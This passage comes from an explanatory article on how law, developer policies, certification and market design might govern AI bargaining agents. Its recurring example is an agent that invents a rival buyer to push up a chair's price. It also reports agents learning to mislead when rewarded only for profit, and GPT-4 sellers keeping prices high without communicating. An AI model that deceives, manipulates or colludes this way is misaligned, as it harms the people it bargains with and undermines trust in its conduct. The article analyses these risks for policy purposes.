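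None of these disclosure rules would have protected the chair buyer from an agent that said "I'm an AI acting for the shop" and then invented the rival. Participants in the persuasion experiments were not protected by knowing that a chatbot was arguing for one side, either.

### Persuasion the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act goes further and bans some kinds of persuasion. It has applied since February 2025. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

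The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), applies only to a system that meets all of its conditions. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes most of the wording. The first condition is that someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so the ban can apply to the developer as well as the shop.

For the ban to apply, the system must also use a subliminal technique, which works beyond a person's consciousness, or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one. The invented buyer is deceptive. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, so despite the word "purposefully", a shop isn't excused just because it never told its agent to lie. Bargaining agents can learn to mislead people without such an instruction when their training rewards only profit.

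Next, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. A buyer who pays $65 instead of $55 because of a false rival arguably meets this test. Ordinary salesmanship often doesn't, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that advertising which uses AI to match people's preferences is not inherently manipulative.

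Finally, the distorted decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that this harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) adds that the distortion must have a plausible causal link to the harm. The case against the shop fails on this condition because $10 is not significant harm to most people.

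The shop might tell the same lie to 10,000 buyers and take $100,000 from them. The article mentions harm to a group of persons, so a regulator could try to add up the small losses, but it would first have to establish that the article allows this. The threshold is sensible because without it a regulator could treat every exaggerated sales pitch as one of the most serious offences in the Act. But it also makes the ban weakest against the small, frequent and hard-to-notice losses that agents are best at causing.

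The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require deception, so an agent could break it using only true statements. Freshfields gives the example of insurance pricing that exploits people's circumstances to charge lower-income customers more. For the ban to apply, the system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that invents a rival buyer because it has worked out that the real one is confused by age exploits a listed vulnerability, but $10 would probably still be too little to count as significant harm. The article doesn't list being in a hurry, which sellers exploit more often.

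### Deceptive sales practices

Ordinary consumer law covers the lie about the chair more easily. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids a business to give a consumer false information that is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it does not require significant harm. It also bans outright a false claim that an offer will last only a very short time, made to force an immediate decision. Authorities can require a business to produce evidence for its factual claims, so they could make the shop show them the rival's bid.

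American federal law works in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice. A made-up rival bid that raises the price meets both tests. Individuals can't sue under this federal law, but many state laws let them sue over the same conduct.

Both systems apply whether a person or a program made the claim. The European Commission's guidelines on agents confirm that disclosing the use of AI doesn't release a seller from its duties under consumer law or make an illegal AI system legal.

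These laws mainly protect consumers from businesses, so the result depends on who is bargaining. The table applies European rules to the same lie in four situations. The answers on Article 5 are judgements, because the Act sets no threshold for a significant loss.

| Who lies to whom | Loss | Consumer law | Article 5(1)(a) | Claim for misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop to a consumer | $10 | Forbidden | Harm too small | Possible, rarely worth the cost |
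| Private seller to a private buyer | $10 | Doesn't apply | Harm too small | Possible, rarely worth the cost |
| Property developer to a home buyer | $30,000 | Forbidden | Probably banned | Worth pursuing |
| Large manufacturer to a small supplier | $30,000 | Doesn't apply | Uncertain | Possible, but may cost the supplier a customer |

Private sellers matter because cheap agents could bring the tactics businesses use to millions of small sales that consumer law doesn't cover. A small supplier does have a legal claim, but it is in a weak position because using that claim means suing a company it depends on.

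An agent's lie may be easier to prove than a person's. A salesperson who invents a rival bidder over the phone usually leaves no record, but an agent's messages can be checked against the list of bids it received. This only works if the company keeps both records and someone has a reason to ask for them.

### What AI developers prohibit

Developers' own rules could stop such a lie before it reaches the buyer, but the best-known policies on persuasion concern much larger dangers. OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous models. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and tracked only risks that met five conditions. One was that the harm be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI left persuasion to its rules on how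 models behave, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It committed to watch for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale. The company's experiments on policy, money and health help measure this ability.

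The two companies disagree less than this suggests, because both use these frameworks only for disasters. They differ over whether persuasion could cause a disaster and whether anyone can usefully test for it. AI outperformed expert persuaders, which supports Google DeepMind's decision to keep measuring persuasion. But covert argument had a weak effect, which suggests that a model's test score alone would overstate the danger.

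For everyday bargaining, rules about a model's conduct matter more. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. An agent that followed this rule would keep the shop's limit secret but would not invent a buyer. Models may not follow such rules, and the PieArena results, which include a Claude model from before this constitution, are a good reason to check. Developers could publish how often each new model lies in standard bargaining exercises, and buyers of the model would learn more from that than from a written principle.

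### Certifying agents

The unnoticed losses in Project Deal are the main argument for having someone else test agents. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with human intermediaries. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client, which is meant to catch mistakes like the duplicate snowboard.

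An agent can pass every test alone and still do harm in a market. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues rewarded language-model agents for choosing the same name as their partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had shown that preference individually. The same can happen with pricing. GPT-4 sellers kept prices high without communicating, and an examiner who tested each seller separately would find nothing to object to.

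Certifiers could test agents in groups, with rival companies' models and realistic instructions. They would have to repeat the tests whenever a provider updated its model. This would cost much more than a single test, and large providers could afford it more easily than a consumer group with one small model. Certification still seems worthwhile for detecting faults in individual agents, such as overspending, revealing their limits or inventing facts.

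### A duty of loyalty

Human agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty. An estate agent, for example, may not take a secret payment from the other side. Software can't owe a legal duty because it isn't a legal person, so lawmakers would have to place the duty on the company that provides it. The duty would forbid the company from steering users towards a partner's store, a danger that Proskauer also describes.

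But a popular provider will often supply the agents on both sides. Every extra dollar its agent wins for the seller comes from a buyer the provider owes the same loyalty. A law firm would normally turn one of them away, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users can't do that. Loyalty would therefore have to mean something narrower than getting each user the best result. The provider could promise to follow each user's instructions, keep their secrets from the other side and take no payment for steering them. It would also have to give both sides equally good agents, or tell them if it doesn't.

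An agent can be loyal without being allowed to lie. American lawyers must serve their clients faithfully, but their professional rules forbid false statements of material fact to the other side. The rules generally tolerate bluffing about the price a client would accept. Many hagglers draw the same line between saying "I can't go below $60" and inventing a rival offer. An agent can also consider other people's interests without making its principal much worse off. In Project Swap, agents told to be ruthless did better than those told to look after everyone, but by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

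### Designed markets

Rules for individual agents do not determine how the market as a whole develops. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose designing that market deliberately. They classify agent markets by origin (spontaneous or designed) and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. They expect the present course to lead to an unplanned market closely connected to the human economy. Their alternatives include giving each person's agent an equal budget to bid for scarce resources, directing groups of agents towards shared goals, and building systems that verify identities and record reputations.

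A designed market could deal with the invented buyer more simply than any of the bans. If every bid has to come from a verified account, the buyer's agent can check with the market whether a live bid of $63 exists, without learning who made it, and nobody has to prove harm. A designed market could also stop runaway prices. Baronchelli recalls that in 2011 two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology textbook cost more than $23 million. A rule that paused trading after a tenfold rise would have stopped the increase early.

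Project Deal showed that equal budgets would not make bargaining equal. A more serious objection is that whoever designs and runs the market decides which agents can enter, which offers they see first and who wins a dispute, and may earn fees from one side. Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. He would divide the operator's powers among different institutions, as existing markets do.

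Open standards could reduce the operator's power by letting agents carry their terms from one platform to another. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* discusses one such proposal, the Legal Context Protocol, which would attach legal terms to an agent's transactions in a form that others can find and verify. Before bidding, a chair buyer's agent could then check which law applies and who would hear a complaint. Whoever hears it would still need the power to order the shop to return $10, and the procedure would have to be cheap enough to make a claim that small worthwhile.
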